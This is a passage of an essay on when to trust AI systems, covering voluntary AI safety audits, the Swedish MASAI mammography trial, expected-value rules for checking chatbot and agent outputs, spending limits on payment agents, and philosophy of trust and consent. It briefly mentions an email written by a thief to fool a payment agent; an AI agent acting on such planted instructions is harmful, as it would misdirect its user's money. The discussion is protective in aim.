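The largest gap is in the subjects covered. thezvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Even if all four do excellent work, the public might still be unable to tell whether the company keeps those commitments. OpenAI also acknowledges that METR's assessment is narrower than the one METR proposed in October. Anthropic's pledge deserves the same questions about subjects, staff and publication, because OpenAI also started with the phrase "employee-level access".

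### Voluntary audits and compulsory ones

OpenAI says its new assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September 2026. According to ITPro, OpenAI described the commitment as agreeing to "independent assessments of our safety controls". A company could meet the requirement of independence by hiring a demanding investigator or a firm that wants to be hired again next year. In *Schellman CEO*, a Fortune opinion article about a "giant loophole" in the deal, Desai (2026) asks who audits the AI auditors. This is a good question, although she runs a company that sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules about who may provide it.

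A voluntary agreement is weakest on independence and access. The checker knows that the company can choose somebody else next time, which is the pressure Wijk and colleagues described. Illinois's SB 315 instead provides for audits from 2028. A legal duty can remove the fear that one harsh report will end all outside checking, because the company can't decide to go without an auditor. Whether it does more depends on who chooses and pays the auditor, what the auditor can see, and how much of the report the public can read.

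Financial audits have long been compulsory, but an auditor can sign off on accounts without properly checking them. David Friehling, who worked from a small suburban office, approved the accounts of Madoff's firm for years. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and admitted that he hadn't carried out proper audits. Before Madoff's business collapsed, the advisory firm Aksia looked into Friehling, found that his practice seemed far too small to audit one that large, and told its clients not to invest.

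## Work out how far to rely on a system

Aksia's clients only had to decide whether to give Madoff their money, and a serious doubt about his auditor was enough to settle that. People who use AI systems usually have more options. They can rely on a chatbot for recipes but not for legal advice, or let an agent draft their emails for a month before letting it send any.

A system that does well at one task may do badly at another. *Effectiveness of ChatGPT, Google Gemini, and Microsoft Copilot* tested the three chatbots on Thai questions about medicines. ChatGPT got every question about side effects right, but all three did badly on children's medicines, herbal supplements and identifying drugs. The test had only four questions of each kind, so the exact scores mean little. Still, a parent who has come to trust a chatbot about her own tablets has little reason yet to trust it about her child's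 medicines.

Trust also comes in degrees. The more a person trusts a system, the more she lets it do before she checks. Peters and Visser distinguish "overtrust", which leads people to accept a system's wrong answers, from "disuse", which leads them to ignore its right ones. Making people trust a system more reduces disuse but increases overtrust, so the aim should be to match trust to performance, which takes some arithmetic.

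### What a recall letter means

In an invented example of AI-supported mammography, 6 women in every 1,000 have breast cancer. Screening detects 90 per cent of cancers and raises a false alarm for 3 per cent of the women who don't have cancer. A woman called back for more tests then has about a 15 per cent chance of having cancer, but she might guess 90 per cent, since the screening detects 90 per cent of cancers.

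The sum is easier with 10,000 women. Sixty of them have cancer, and screening finds 54 and misses 6. Of the other 9,940, 3 per cent get a false alarm, which is about 298 women. The clinic therefore recalls 54 + 298 = 352 women, and the share of them who have cancer is

54 / 352 ≈ 15%.

False alarms outnumber real cancers because there are so many more healthy women to raise them about.

The clinic clears the remaining 9,648 women, 6 of whom have a missed cancer, or about 6 in 10,000. So a clear result deserves much more trust than a recall, although both come from the same system.

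A clear result is reassuring partly because most women were very unlikely to have cancer before the scan. Suppose a woman has found a lump, and 10 per cent of women with a lump like hers have cancer. With the same detection and false alarm rates, her chance of having a missed cancer after a clear result is about 1 in 90. She shouldn't rely on the scan to rule out cancer.

### The Swedish trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) provides real figures. In the Swedish programme, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, and half of the women in the trial had their scans read this way. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that, for the other half, an AI system first gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scoring 1 to 9, and two read scans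 scoring 10. The system also marked suspicious areas on the higher-scoring scans, but the radiologists first looked at each scan without the marks. They were instructed to recall women whose scans were in the riskiest 1 per cent, unless the alarm was obviously false.

A radiologist therefore read every scan. The women in the AI group relied on a procedure that combined software with one or two people, and the results apply to the whole procedure.

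Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported most of the trial's results in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. The main outcome, the number of interval cancers, took longer because doctors find these cancers after a clear screening and before the next one is due. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported that number in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

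| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Share of recalled women who had cancer | 30% | 26% |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Screening with AI found 29 per cent more cancers per woman screened and required 44 per cent less reading. The share of recalled women who had cancer was about twice as high as in the invented example, mainly because the false alarm rate was about 1.5 per cent instead of 3.

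The rate of interval cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The data are compatible with anything from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers to 18 per cent more. The trial was designed to show that the AI procedure was at most 20 per cent worse, and it did. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* has "Fewer missed cancer cases" in its headline, which is true of the count, but the trial does not establish that AI reduces missed cancers.

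Some interval cancers grow after the scan, so not every one is a mistake. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 20 to 30 per cent of interval cancers already looked highly suspicious on the previous mammogram.

Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without, a statistically significant difference. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so finding a slow-growing cancer that would never have hurt anyone raises it without preventing any harm. The AI procedure found 76 more cancers than the standard procedure but had only 11 fewer interval cancers, so some of these may be harmless. Hernström and colleagues think most of the extra cancers matter, because they were mainly small invasive tumours and there was no increase in the low-grade, non-invasive cancers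 that are most likely to be harmless.

### What the women knew and could refuse

Women learned about the trial from their screening invitation and from text message reminders, which linked to a website with the details in Swedish and English. Anyone who didn't want to take part could tell the staff at her visit and have two radiologists read her scan as usual. Those who took part could withdraw at any time, and nobody told them which group they were in. The Swedish Ethical Review Authority waived the need for written consent. Of the 106,106 women who came for screening, 172 declined, or about 1 in 600.

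A woman who is invited for screening now and has read the trial's results knows that software will sort her scan and that one radiologist will probably read it instead of two. She also knows that most recalled women don't have cancer and that a clear result doesn't rule it out. She doesn't know how the software works out a score, but she meets both conditions of the standard if she can have two radiologists instead. As with other opaque systems, a good record can stand in for an explanation, because most faults in the software would show up in the results as interval cancers or needless recalls.

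She does need figures that apply to her. Gommers and colleagues found that the gain in sensitivity held across ages and breast densities, but their trial did not record race or ethnicity, used one version of one AI system, and had radiologists at a single hospital read all the scans. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of the wider evidence, reports that recalls fell by 20 per cent in a Danish programme and rose by 13 per cent in a Spanish one. It suggests that the difference depends on where a programme sets its threshold and how it settles disagreements, rather than on the algorithm. A woman in Spain should therefore ask for the Spanish programme's results.

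The women in the trial could not have known these figures, because the trial had not produced them yet. They could have understood that researchers were comparing two ways of reading scans and did not know which was better. But nobody knows how many read enough of the letter to learn this. Few women refused, but they may have accepted out of trust or indifference, or never opened the letter.

Other countries have made it easier to refuse, or harder to take part without noticing. The University of Warwick's *Information for the public* describes a British trial that plans to include 660,000 women, who can opt out in person, or by phone or email before the appointment. Some would find a call or email easier than raising an objection with the person about to take their mammogram. In Norway, the Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *Consent to study participation AIMS Norway* asks for written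 consent, so each woman at least has to do something before she joins.

### When a check is worth making

A woman with a bad headache asks a chatbot whether she can take another dose of a painkiller. She can act on the answer or ring a pharmacist first.

Let *p* be the chance that the answer is wrong, *c* the chance that the pharmacist catches the mistake if there is one, *L* the loss if she acts on a wrong answer, and *K* the cost of the call. If she doesn't check, her expected loss is *p* × *L*. If she checks, she pays *K*, and she still loses *L* if the answer was wrong and the pharmacist missed it, so her expected cost is *K* + *p* × (1 − *c*) × *L*. Checking is cheaper when

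*p* × *c* × *L* > *K*.

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the chatbot is wrong 2 per cent of the time, the pharmacist catches 90 per cent of mistakes, a mistake costs £5,000 and the call costs £10 of her time. Then

0.02 × 0.9 × £5,000 = £90,

so she spends £10 to save an expected £90. It may not feel like a bargain. In 98 calls out of 100 the chatbot was right, and she may conclude that she is wasting her time. But over 100 such questions she would spend £1,000 and avoid about £9,000 of losses.

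Checking stops paying when the expected saving falls to £10, which happens at an error rate of

£10 / (0.9 × £5,000) ≈ 0.22%,

or about 1 wrong answer in 450. A cheaper check changes this a lot. If reading the packet costs her 10p of time and catches mistakes as well as the pharmacist does, it is worth doing until the chatbot is wrong less than once in 45,000 answers. *The Checking Problem* (2026) makes a similar point about firms that buy AI tools. It advises them to ask whether a tool knows when it is wrong and whether they can trace its citations, because the cost of checking may limit its use more than its mistakes do.

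The rule assumes that the pharmacist never talks her out of a right answer, and it leaves out the option of ignoring the chatbot. Suppose that ignoring a correct "yes" costs her £40, because she needlessly puts up with a headache, and that the £10 check is never wrong. Then she should accept the answer if the chance that it is wrong is below 0.2 per cent, ignore it if the chance is above 75 per cent, and check in between. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) proves that the best policy has two thresholds like these, one for accepting an answer and one for ignoring it.

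A check is also worthless if no result would change what she does. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026), researchers gave AI models 74 scenarios in which they could pay to test a partner before relying on it. In 17 of them, neither available test would have helped, even if free. In another scenario, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that reduced the expected loss by only 0.046.

When a system improves, just as many mistakes may get through, because people may check it less. Suppose that each minute of checking catches half of the remaining mistakes, a minute costs £1 and a mistake costs £100. Another minute is worth spending as long as more than 2 per cent of the answers are still wrong. If the system starts out wrong 16 per cent of the time, a sensible person checks each answer for three minutes, which brings the rate down to 2 per cent. If a new version is wrong only 4 per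 cent of the time, she checks for one minute and also reaches 2 per cent. The improvement saves her two minutes per answer but doesn't reduce the number of mistakes that get through. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) predicts this result for people who judge the error rate correctly, though it depends on how quickly checking finds mistakes.

### What the error rate might really be

Two per cent is a plausible error rate for a chatbot's answers about medicines. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* compared chatbots' statements about 20 cancer drugs with expert fact sheets and found a mean accuracy of 97.6 per cent for Gemini and 92.7 per cent for Copilot.

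The woman with the headache is asking a harder kind of question, because the chatbot has to apply the dosing rules to what she has already taken. In *Can I Take Another Dose?*, Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 230 questions about paracetamol and ibuprofen, most of them from Reddit. The right answer could be yes, no, or that the question lacked necessary information. The models answered between 44.8 and 62.2 per cent correctly. GPT-4o-mini approved two 2,000 mg doses of paracetamol a day because the total stayed within the daily limit of 4,000 mg, but it failed to apply the 1,000 mg limit for a single dose.

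These were mostly small or mid-range models, and people may be more likely to post on Reddit about confusing cases, so a leading model might do much better on everyday questions. But the results show why an overall error rate is the wrong number to put into the rule. If a chatbot wrongly tells the woman to wait, her headache lasts longer, but if it wrongly tells her to go ahead, she may damage her liver. GPT-5.6-terra was wrong on 45 per cent of the questions, but it approved only 17 of the 114 forbidden doses (15 per cent).

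She should also work out how likely a "yes" is to be wrong, using the same calculation as for the recall letter. GPT-5.6-terra answered yes correctly to 38 questions and wrongly to those 17, so at least 30 per cent of its yeses were wrong. The figure is high partly because half of the questions were about forbidden doses. Somebody who asks mostly about permitted doses would get fewer wrong yeses from the same model.

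Asking a system the same question again is a poor way to check its answer. GPT-5.6-terra gave its most common answer to a question 94 per cent of the time, including when that answer was wrong.

### How sure people are

Few users have an error rate to put into the rule, so they go by how convincing the answer seems. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well this works. People read a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. On the multiple-choice questions, they generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

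People were also bad at telling the models' right answers from wrong ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, they had more confidence in the right one only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The models' internal probabilities for their own answers were higher for the right one 75 to 78 per cent of the time. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about reliability that the models' explanations didn't convey. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting mistakes.

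The models in that study are old, but the researchers also found a remedy that may still be useful. People's confidence tracked accuracy much better when the wording matched the model's internal confidence, for example when a doubtful answer began with "I am not sure". This works only if the stated confidence is honest. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' stated confidence averaged 88 per cent, while their answers were right 79 per cent of the time, and that the gap grew as the questions got harder. The reply to "How sure are you?" is therefore least reliable on hard questions, where the user most needs it.

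Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that experience often doesn't correct people's estimates of how reliable a system is. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, people answered difficult questions about science, logic and probability and then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. Some assistants always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the accurate assistant 67 per cent of the time and the inaccurate one 21 per cent. Without that feedback, the inaccurate assistant persuaded them 48 per cent of the time and the accurate one 38 per cent, though the researchers treat the two as equally persuasive.

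The woman with the headache rarely gets feedback of this kind. If she takes one dose too many and feels fine, she may trust the chatbot more next time. She probably won't notice the problem herself. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) surveyed chatbot users and found that 95.4 per cent were at least somewhat confident that they could judge the accuracy of the answers.

### An agent with a bank card

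The rule needs more care when the size of a mistake varies a lot. Suppose a woman who runs a small business is choosing between two agents to handle her email and payments, and each would do 1,000 jobs a year. (All the figures here are invented.) The first makes 20 mistakes a year, such as booking the wrong room, and each costs her £5. The second makes only 2, but one in ten of its mistakes sends £10,000 to the wrong account. Its expected cost is

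2 × 0.1 × £10,000 = £2,000 a year,

compared with £100 for the first agent. The second makes a tenth as many mistakes and costs twenty times as much.

Even £2,000 a year is a misleading figure, because she will lose almost nothing in about 82 per cent of years and £10,000 in most of the others. A bank with a million customers can treat such losses as a steady cost, but a single £10,000 loss may force her to close her business.

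She won't see the danger from her own experience. An agent with a disaster rate of 3 in 1,000 would still get through 1,000 jobs without a disaster about 5 per cent of the time, so a clean record over 1,000 jobs doesn't rule out that rate. Ordinary jobs also reveal little about what the agent would do with an email that a thief has written to fool it.

She has more control over the size of the loss than over the error rate. If her bank blocks the agent from spending more than £100 without her approval, the worst unapproved payment costs £100, and the expected loss from such payments falls from £2,000 a year to £20. She also needs a monthly limit, or the agent could make the same £100 mistake forty times. The bank should enforce both limits, because an instruction in the agent's prompt works only if the agent follows it.

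Approval steps are the check from the headache case, and they work best when there are few of them. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 jobs are payments and each approval takes 50p worth of her time. If she approves only the payments and catches 90 per cent of the bad ones, she spends £25 a year to save £1,800. If she has to approve all 1,000 jobs, she will start clicking without reading. If she then catches only 20 per cent, she spends £500 to save £400. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that shallow review becomes a rational choice when the harm feels remote, even for people who mean to be careful. Its author's agent can propose changes to his website but cannot publish a page or write to the live database.

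Making actions reversible also reduces the loss. The agent could schedule payments for the next morning and send her a list each evening. If she cancels three-quarters of the wrong ones, the expected loss falls from £2,000 to £500. The agent could also save emails as drafts and move files to a folder instead of deleting them. But this helps only if somebody notices the mistake while it can still be undone, so a 12-hour delay is little help if she reads the lists only on Fridays.

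The financial limits don't stop the agent from emailing a customer's private details to the wrong person, so she has to set separate limits on what it can read and whom it can write to.

### When to cut back

A new version or a new kind of task is a reason to check more closely again. The new version may well be better on average but worse at the one thing she uses it for. An agent that has paid electricity bills for a year has no record yet of negotiating a lease. In either case, she can return to the low limits and frequent checks she started with, and relax them as good results accumulate.

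An unexplained failure is more worrying than it may seem. Suppose she is 95 per cent sure that her agent still makes a mistake in 1 job in 1,000, as it did last year, but allows a 5 per cent chance that something has changed and it now makes a mistake in 1 job in 20. Then it pays the wrong supplier and nobody can find out why. The chance that something has changed is now

(0.05 × 0.05) / (0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 72%.

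After one failure, she has gone from fairly confident in the agent to fairly suspicious of it. If she learns that the supplier had sent the wrong account number, she can go back to her earlier estimate, because a sound agent would have been just as likely to fail as a faulty one.

It helps to decide beforehand what will happen when the system fails. In the MASAI trial, the software failed to analyse 342 scans, and those women got the standard procedure. A clinic that had laid off half its radiologists might have had nobody to read those scans.

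A user who stops checking because she has calculated that it isn't worth the effort will miss these signs, and won't find out whether the error rate has changed. The rule for a single check therefore undervalues checking, since each check also provides information about later answers. She could keep checking a random sample, perhaps 1 job in 20, long after it stops being worthwhile to check every job.

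### Losses that fall on other people

To do the sums, somebody has to put a money value on every loss, but a £5,000 loss may be a nuisance to one person and leave another without her home. The sums also add up losses and savings regardless of whose they are. When a business owner's agent leaks a customer's details, the owner still benefits from the time the agent saved her, while the customer bears the harm. The owner can accept a risk to her own bank account, but it is much less clear that she can accept one on her customer's behalf, however low the error rate is.

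The design of the MASAI trial involved a choice of this kind. With the radiologists' workload in mind, its researchers decided in advance to regard the AI procedure as no worse than two radiologists if it led to at most 20 per cent more interval cancers. There were 93 interval cancers with two radiologists, so a 20 per cent increase would have meant about 19 more. The results were better than that, and the time saved may help other patients, since breast radiologists are scarce. But any extra cancers would have affected the women screened, not the radiologists whose working hours the software reduced. The ethics authority approved the trial as a whole, and a woman who objected could only decline to take part herself.

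## What to do when people cannot understand or cannot refuse

A Swedish woman who disliked the idea of the software could tell the staff and have two radiologists read her scan. But a newborn doesn't know what his mother is giving him to drink, and he would starve if he refused it all. If trust is well placed only when people understand what is proposed and can refuse it, then the newborn's trust is badly placed, and so is a lot of the trust that keeps people alive.

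That seems wrong, and the word "only" in O'Neill's sentence causes the problem. It helps to see how many people this affects before deciding what to do, because they fall short of the standard for quite different reasons.

### People who never had a choice

Baier thought moral philosophers had overlooked trust partly because they focused on contracts, which adults of roughly equal power make with each other. A baby can't make a contract, because he can't say what he is relying on his parents for and has no power to hold them to it.

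She suggested that babies are born with some trust, because a baby who rejected all food from other people would not survive. Nobody has to win this trust, and it lasts until somebody destroys it. She also thought this early trust explains how trust is possible at all, because trust is much easier to keep going than to start. If everyone began life suspicious of everyone else, it would be a miracle if anybody ever came to trust.

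An older child's best reason to trust her parents is that they love her, because then whatever is good for her is also good for them. Even a child who thinks her parents prefer her brother may notice that they are proud of her and want the family name to continue, and conclude that they will look after her health. A baby has no such evidence, but it would be silly to call him careless when he isn't able to judge whom to trust. His trust can be well placed only in the sense that his parents deserve it.

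Adults can lose the ability to consent too. A man who arrives at a hospital unconscious after a car crash can't place his trust in the surgeon well or badly, because he doesn't know she exists. *Principlism and contemporary ethical considerations for providers of transgender health care* lists the usual exceptions to consent as unconsciousness, mental incapacity, and emergencies in which a delay could cause harm or death. These exceptions allow the surgeon to operate without his permission, but they don't specify what she owes him while he can't give it.

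Uniacke (2013), in *Respect for Autonomy in Medical Ethics*, begins with the case of Mr Burke, who had a degenerative brain condition. By his mid-forties he depended on a wheelchair and his speech was impaired, and he was going to lose the ability to speak, gesture and swallow. He went to court in England because he feared that doctors would one day stop feeding him through a tube. If his mind was still clear by then, he would understand what they were doing but have no way to object.

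Nearly everybody has difficulty understanding science. John Hardwig, who defended laypeople's trust in experts, thought scientists depend on each other in the same way. One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have produced it alone.

A woman offered a vaccine can understand the proposal and refuse it without evaluating the trials, just as she can when a surgeon proposes an operation. The standard fits less well when she has to accept a scientific claim, such as that smoking causes cancer. Nobody forces her to believe it, but she can't simply decide whether to. Baier points out that most of us can't accept the invitation "Trust me!" at will, so it is hard to say what being able to refuse would mean.

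People also depend on systems that everyone uses. In *The Value of Trust*, Simpson (2023) describes modern dependence on other people as both deep and broad. It is deep because most of us probably couldn't provide our own food, clothes and clean water even if we wanted to, and broad because we do hardly anything entirely by ourselves. He mentions *The Day of the Triffids*, a novel in which almost everyone goes blind overnight and the survivors discover how much of their lives depended on other people doing their jobs.

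People can avoid some of these systems if they accept the expense or inconvenience, as they can with tap water. But O'Neill says people cannot opt out of public goods or public harms. For example, a woman who distrusts other drivers is still exposed to them when she crosses the road, even if she sells her car.

### When trusting means no longer asking

The objection so far has been that the standard is too demanding for people who lack information, ability or options. A more radical version is that the standard may also conflict with the nature of trust, if the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen is right in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*.

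Nguyen argues that one important kind of trust consists in not asking whether the trusted thing will do its job. He trusts the pavement when he walks along it thinking about something else. In a muddy field full of gopher holes, he relies on the ground to hold him up but doesn't trust it, so he examines it before each step. A beginner halfway up a cliff may likewise rely on her rope for her life while worrying that it will snap, even if she knows that modern ropes hardly ever break. One training method is to have climbers jump off again and again, from a little higher each time, until falling bores them. This turns their evidence that the rope is safe into trust, because they stop thinking about whether it will hold.

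A person can trust something and still sometimes have doubts about it. Nguyen describes trust as a disposition not to question, with some resistance to starting to question again. For example, one uneven paving stone doesn't make him suspicious of pavements. A researcher who studies the unreliability of memory still trusts her own if she turns up for her dentist's appointment without wondering whether she imagined it.

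He thinks people need this attitude because they have limited time and attention. By dropping their guard, they can make other people and things part of how they think and act. He uses this to explain why people feel betrayed by objects, a feeling most philosophers think makes no sense. If a shelf collapses, he is annoyed. If his phone starts scrolling at random, he reacts much more sharply, closer to how he would feel if he lost control of his own hand, though he doesn't claim that the phone has behaved immorally. He presents this attitude as one kind of trust, alongside the kind people have in each other.

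Nguyen's account would let people trust an AI system without having to decide whether it is an agent. He doesn't think that trusting a system always means trusting its designers, partly because designers often don't understand what they have built. His other reason is that a climber with an old rope has to ask what has happened to that rope, however good the manufacturer is.

It also makes the standard look strange. A climber who reconsiders her rope at every move, and stays ready to refuse it, doesn't trust it at all, and she probably climbs worse as a result. Similarly, someone who stops before every meeting to ask whether she understands her calendar will miss meetings.

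But the same account explains why unquestioning trust in a tool can be dangerous. Nguyen says that such trust gives the tool a direct line into a person's reasoning. If a user stops questioning her calendar and it fails, she may miss an appointment. If she stops questioning a chatbot that she consults about her health, her money and her sister, a fault in it can affect almost anything she does. Her resistance to doubt saves her a lot of time when the tool is good, but it also means that she may get several bad answers before she starts questioning the tool again.

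### Can a narrower standard survive?

One way to save the standard is to apply it only to the decision to start trusting. Nguyen's account allows this. He separates what trust is from the basis on which a person came to trust, and says that someone can question a rope, look for justification, decide to trust it, and only then stop asking. The woman who runs a small business could find out what her agent can do, set its limits, and then get on with her work.

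This is an improvement, but ropes wear out, and companies replace the model behind a familiar name. So the standard has to apply again whenever the proposal changes or something goes wrong. That is far less demanding than constant vigilance, and it fits Nguyen's point that good evidence can overcome the unquestioning attitude.

It doesn't help with the many kinds of trust that, as Baier noted, begin without a choice. A baby doesn't decide to trust, and neither did an adult who has been drinking tap water since before she could talk. We could ask her to think about it now, but if she has no alternative, it's unclear what thinking about it would achieve.

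Another suggestion is that the standard applies only between strangers. It would be odd, and rather insulting, to ask a friend for an account of her honesty before telling her a secret. Simpson argues that trust matters to people partly because of what it shows about their relationships, and that trusting someone is a way of respecting her. In his hard cases, these reasons for trust conflict with the evidence, as when a friend says she is innocent despite strong evidence against her. Even so, he concludes that trust should normally follow the evidence.

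Limiting the standard to strangers would apply it to some of the people whose proposals we are least able to understand or refuse, and exempt close relationships where it is needed. The surgeon who treats the unconscious man is a stranger to him, and so are the people who run the waterworks and almost everyone on the road. A husband who handles all the money and tells his wife not to worry about it is no stranger, but she would be wise to understand what he is doing. Baier herself warned that exploitation thrives on trust as much as justice does.

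So the standard works for people who could have understood and refused, at the points when it makes sense to ask. Everyone else had little control over how they gave their trust, so it makes more sense to start by asking what the party with the power has to do.

### Duties that don't depend on the patient

O'Neill's alternative is a Kantian idea of autonomy, which she calls "principled autonomy". *'You have to put a lot of trust in me'* explains it as universal self-legislation, which means acting on principles that everyone could adopt, whether or not the person acting feels free.

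Deception fails this test because a liar needs other people to believe him. If everyone lied whenever it suited them, people would stop believing each other, and his lies would no longer work. O'Neill thinks coercion fails too, because people who are being coerced can't themselves act on a principle of coercion, so it couldn't be a principle for all.

This gives the stronger party two duties that hold whether or not the weaker party can consent. A surgeon may not lie to a patient with dementia about what is in the syringe just because the patient can't give valid consent. The duties also apply to people who build machines. *'You have to put a lot of trust in me'* examines whether a man called Kyle can legitimately trust Alex, a virtual agent in a mental-health app. Whether or not he can, the company behind such an app may not let users think they are confiding in a human therapist.

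James Wilson objects to this solution in *Is respect for autonomy defensible?* He argues that the wrongness of coercion doesn't follow from principled autonomy. If he is right, principled autonomy is a weak foundation for informed consent.

Coercion might be the harder case because threats, unlike lies, still work when everyone uses them. If the strong always threatened the weak, threats might work even better than they do now, since people would have every reason to take them seriously. That world would be horrible, but the robber wouldn't be undermining his own method as the liar would. O'Neill can reply that the victims still couldn't live by the robber's principle. But that reply depends heavily on what it means to say that everyone "could" adopt a principle, and Wilson and others think she moves too quickly here.

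Derek Parfit raised a different objection. O'Neill had argued earlier, as had the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, that deception and coercion are wrong because nobody can consent to them. *Sufficient Reasons to Act Wrongly* repeats Parfit's counterexample. Unless I lie to you, you will realise that Brown is a murderer, you won't be able to hide that you know, and he will kill you too. The lie seems justified, although you can't consent to it while I am deceiving you. Parfit concluded that deception is often wrong, but not because nobody can consent to it.

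The same problem arises, less dramatically, with people who can't understand their situation. A woman with dementia asks every evening when her husband will be home. He died nine years ago, and each time a nurse tells her, she hears it as if for the first time. Many decent nurses would say he is at work. Thomas notes in a review of O'Neill that she expects people to use practical judgement when applying her general obligations in particular institutions and circumstances, so her view may allow this lie. But the more exceptions this judgement allows, the less the principle protects people who can't notice them.

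The duties not to deceive or coerce also don't always cover neglect. It is hard to lie to a baby, and parents may neglect one without deceiving or coercing him. O'Neill's earlier book *Towards Justice and Virtue* also argues against injury and indifference, and those parts of her ethics matter most for people who can't speak up.

Wilson would base consent on respect for persons as ends in themselves and a liberal commitment to letting individuals make certain kinds of decision for themselves. This works well for competent adults. The baby can't make decisions, so only the principle of respect for persons applies to him. Both philosophers therefore accept obligations to people who can't consent, and they disagree mainly about where those obligations come from.

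### The nurse at night

Perhaps informed consent needs only a practical justification. Doctors need the public to trust them, and patients who fear lies or forced treatment will not seek care. *Using informed consent to save trust* (Eyal, 2012) examines whether this need for trust is a sufficient justification.

Some evidence supports this argument. Eyal cites research linking African Americans' distrust of the medical system to fewer visits to doctors and lower participation in research. That distrust comes partly from the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Visible consent procedures may save lives if they reassure people that nothing like that will happen to them.

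Eyal then imagines a sleeping patient with a drip in his arm. He has refused a drug that would probably do him good. The drug would leave no trace, and nobody outside the medical team would ever know if a nurse added it to the drip. Public trust would be safe, so the argument from trust gives her no reason to hold back. Most people would say she would still be wronging him.

One reply, which the bioethicist Dan Wikler suggested to Eyal, is that such secrets sometimes come out, and the public would then suspect doctors of doing it everywhere. Eyal answers that this can't always be enough. If it were, a clever and completely selfish person who benefited from being trusted would never cheat anyone, even when almost certain to get away with it.

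Consent procedures may also reduce trust. A doctor who says "Don't trust me: you decide!" might seem more trustworthy because she invites scrutiny, or less trustworthy because she has just told her patient not to trust her. In one set of interviews, African American participants thought research consent forms were meant to protect hospitals and doctors from being sued. Eyal says that philosophers can't settle which effect is larger by reasoning alone, and that researchers need to measure it.

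Eyal's argument about competence matters most here. Some people with paranoid schizophrenia can't make rational decisions about treatment, so others decide for them. But these patients are also very distrustful, so if consent existed to protect trust, they would seem to have an especially strong claim to being asked for it. A referee suggested that the trust that counts is everyone else's, since most of us feel safer knowing we would get treatment if we became ill in that way. Eyal replies that the rules for treating such patients shouldn't depend on how many of them there are.

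Eyal was testing a deliberately simple argument, and he allows that trust might support consent in combination with something else. But his examples show a serious weakness in relying on trust alone. Concern for public trust least protects the patients who understand least, because they are also the least likely to find out what somebody did to them or to tell anyone. O'Neill's duty not to deceive applies to the sleeping man whether he finds out or not.

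### What to provide when consent is missing

Understanding a proposal lets a person notice what is wrong with it, and being able to refuse lets her stop it. If she can't do either of these herself, somebody else should be able to do it for her, or the proposal shouldn't be able to do her much harm.

When a child needs an operation, it is natural for a proxy, usually a parent, to decide instead. The proxy should understand what is proposed and be able to refuse it. A father's signature doesn't protect the child if he signs because the surgeon is in a hurry, or because he thinks the hospital will report him if he doesn't. The surgeon can ask him to explain the operation in his own words, as she would ask an adult patient. She should also notice if he has something to gain, which is a greater worry when a nephew decides whether his rich aunt should have expensive treatment.

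Mr Burke had the chance to act as his own proxy by leaving instructions while he could still speak. Such instructions are imperfect because he might later change his mind and be unable to tell anyone. Eyal gives an example in which the change would be obvious. A devout Catholic expects her faith to weaken during a long treatment, so she asks the nuns caring for her to follow her present wishes even if she later objects. Under the usual rules, her later refusal counts as long as she is still able to decide. Her earlier instructions should be used only when she can no longer speak for herself.

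The unconscious man may have left no instructions, and there may be no time to find his wife. The surgeon owes him loyalty, meaning that she uses her power over him for his benefit and not her own. One of Baier's examples helps show what this loyalty permits. If books are about to fall on someone in a library and a stranger shoves her out of the way, she will be grateful, even if it hurts. She won't be grateful if a stranger grabs her from behind to teach her to be more careful, however kindly he meant it. People trust strangers with their immediate safety, but not with their general improvement.

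The surgeon should therefore stop the bleeding and leave anything that can wait until the unconscious man wakes up. She shouldn't remove a harmless cyst just because she is operating nearby, or try out a device she has invented when an ordinary one would do. Baier adds that people with discretion can pass off abuse as an honest mistake, so the surgeon's loyalty isn't enough by itself. Eyal suggests that easy access to the full facts, with serious penalties if an audit finds abuse, could protect patients even if they never learn all the facts themselves. The man can start an audit when he recovers, or his family can if he doesn't.

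Laypeople often need limits on what anyone may propose to them when they can't judge the science involved. A shopper with a headache can't judge the chemistry of forty painkillers, but she doesn't have to if a regulator has kept the most dangerous ones off the shelf. Any mistakes she still makes will usually be less serious. The limits apply even to people who would happily agree to what they rule out.

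*The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks* considers justifying such limits on the grounds that people's power to consent extends as far as having it is in their interests. It may not be in a healthy, happy person's interests to be able to give others permission to kill her. Advocates of euthanasia can accept that and still think that a terminally ill person who is suffering should have this power. It is difficult to decide how finely to divide the cases. A ban on all risky experiments might protect many people who misunderstand them, but it would also stop well-informed volunteers from taking part.

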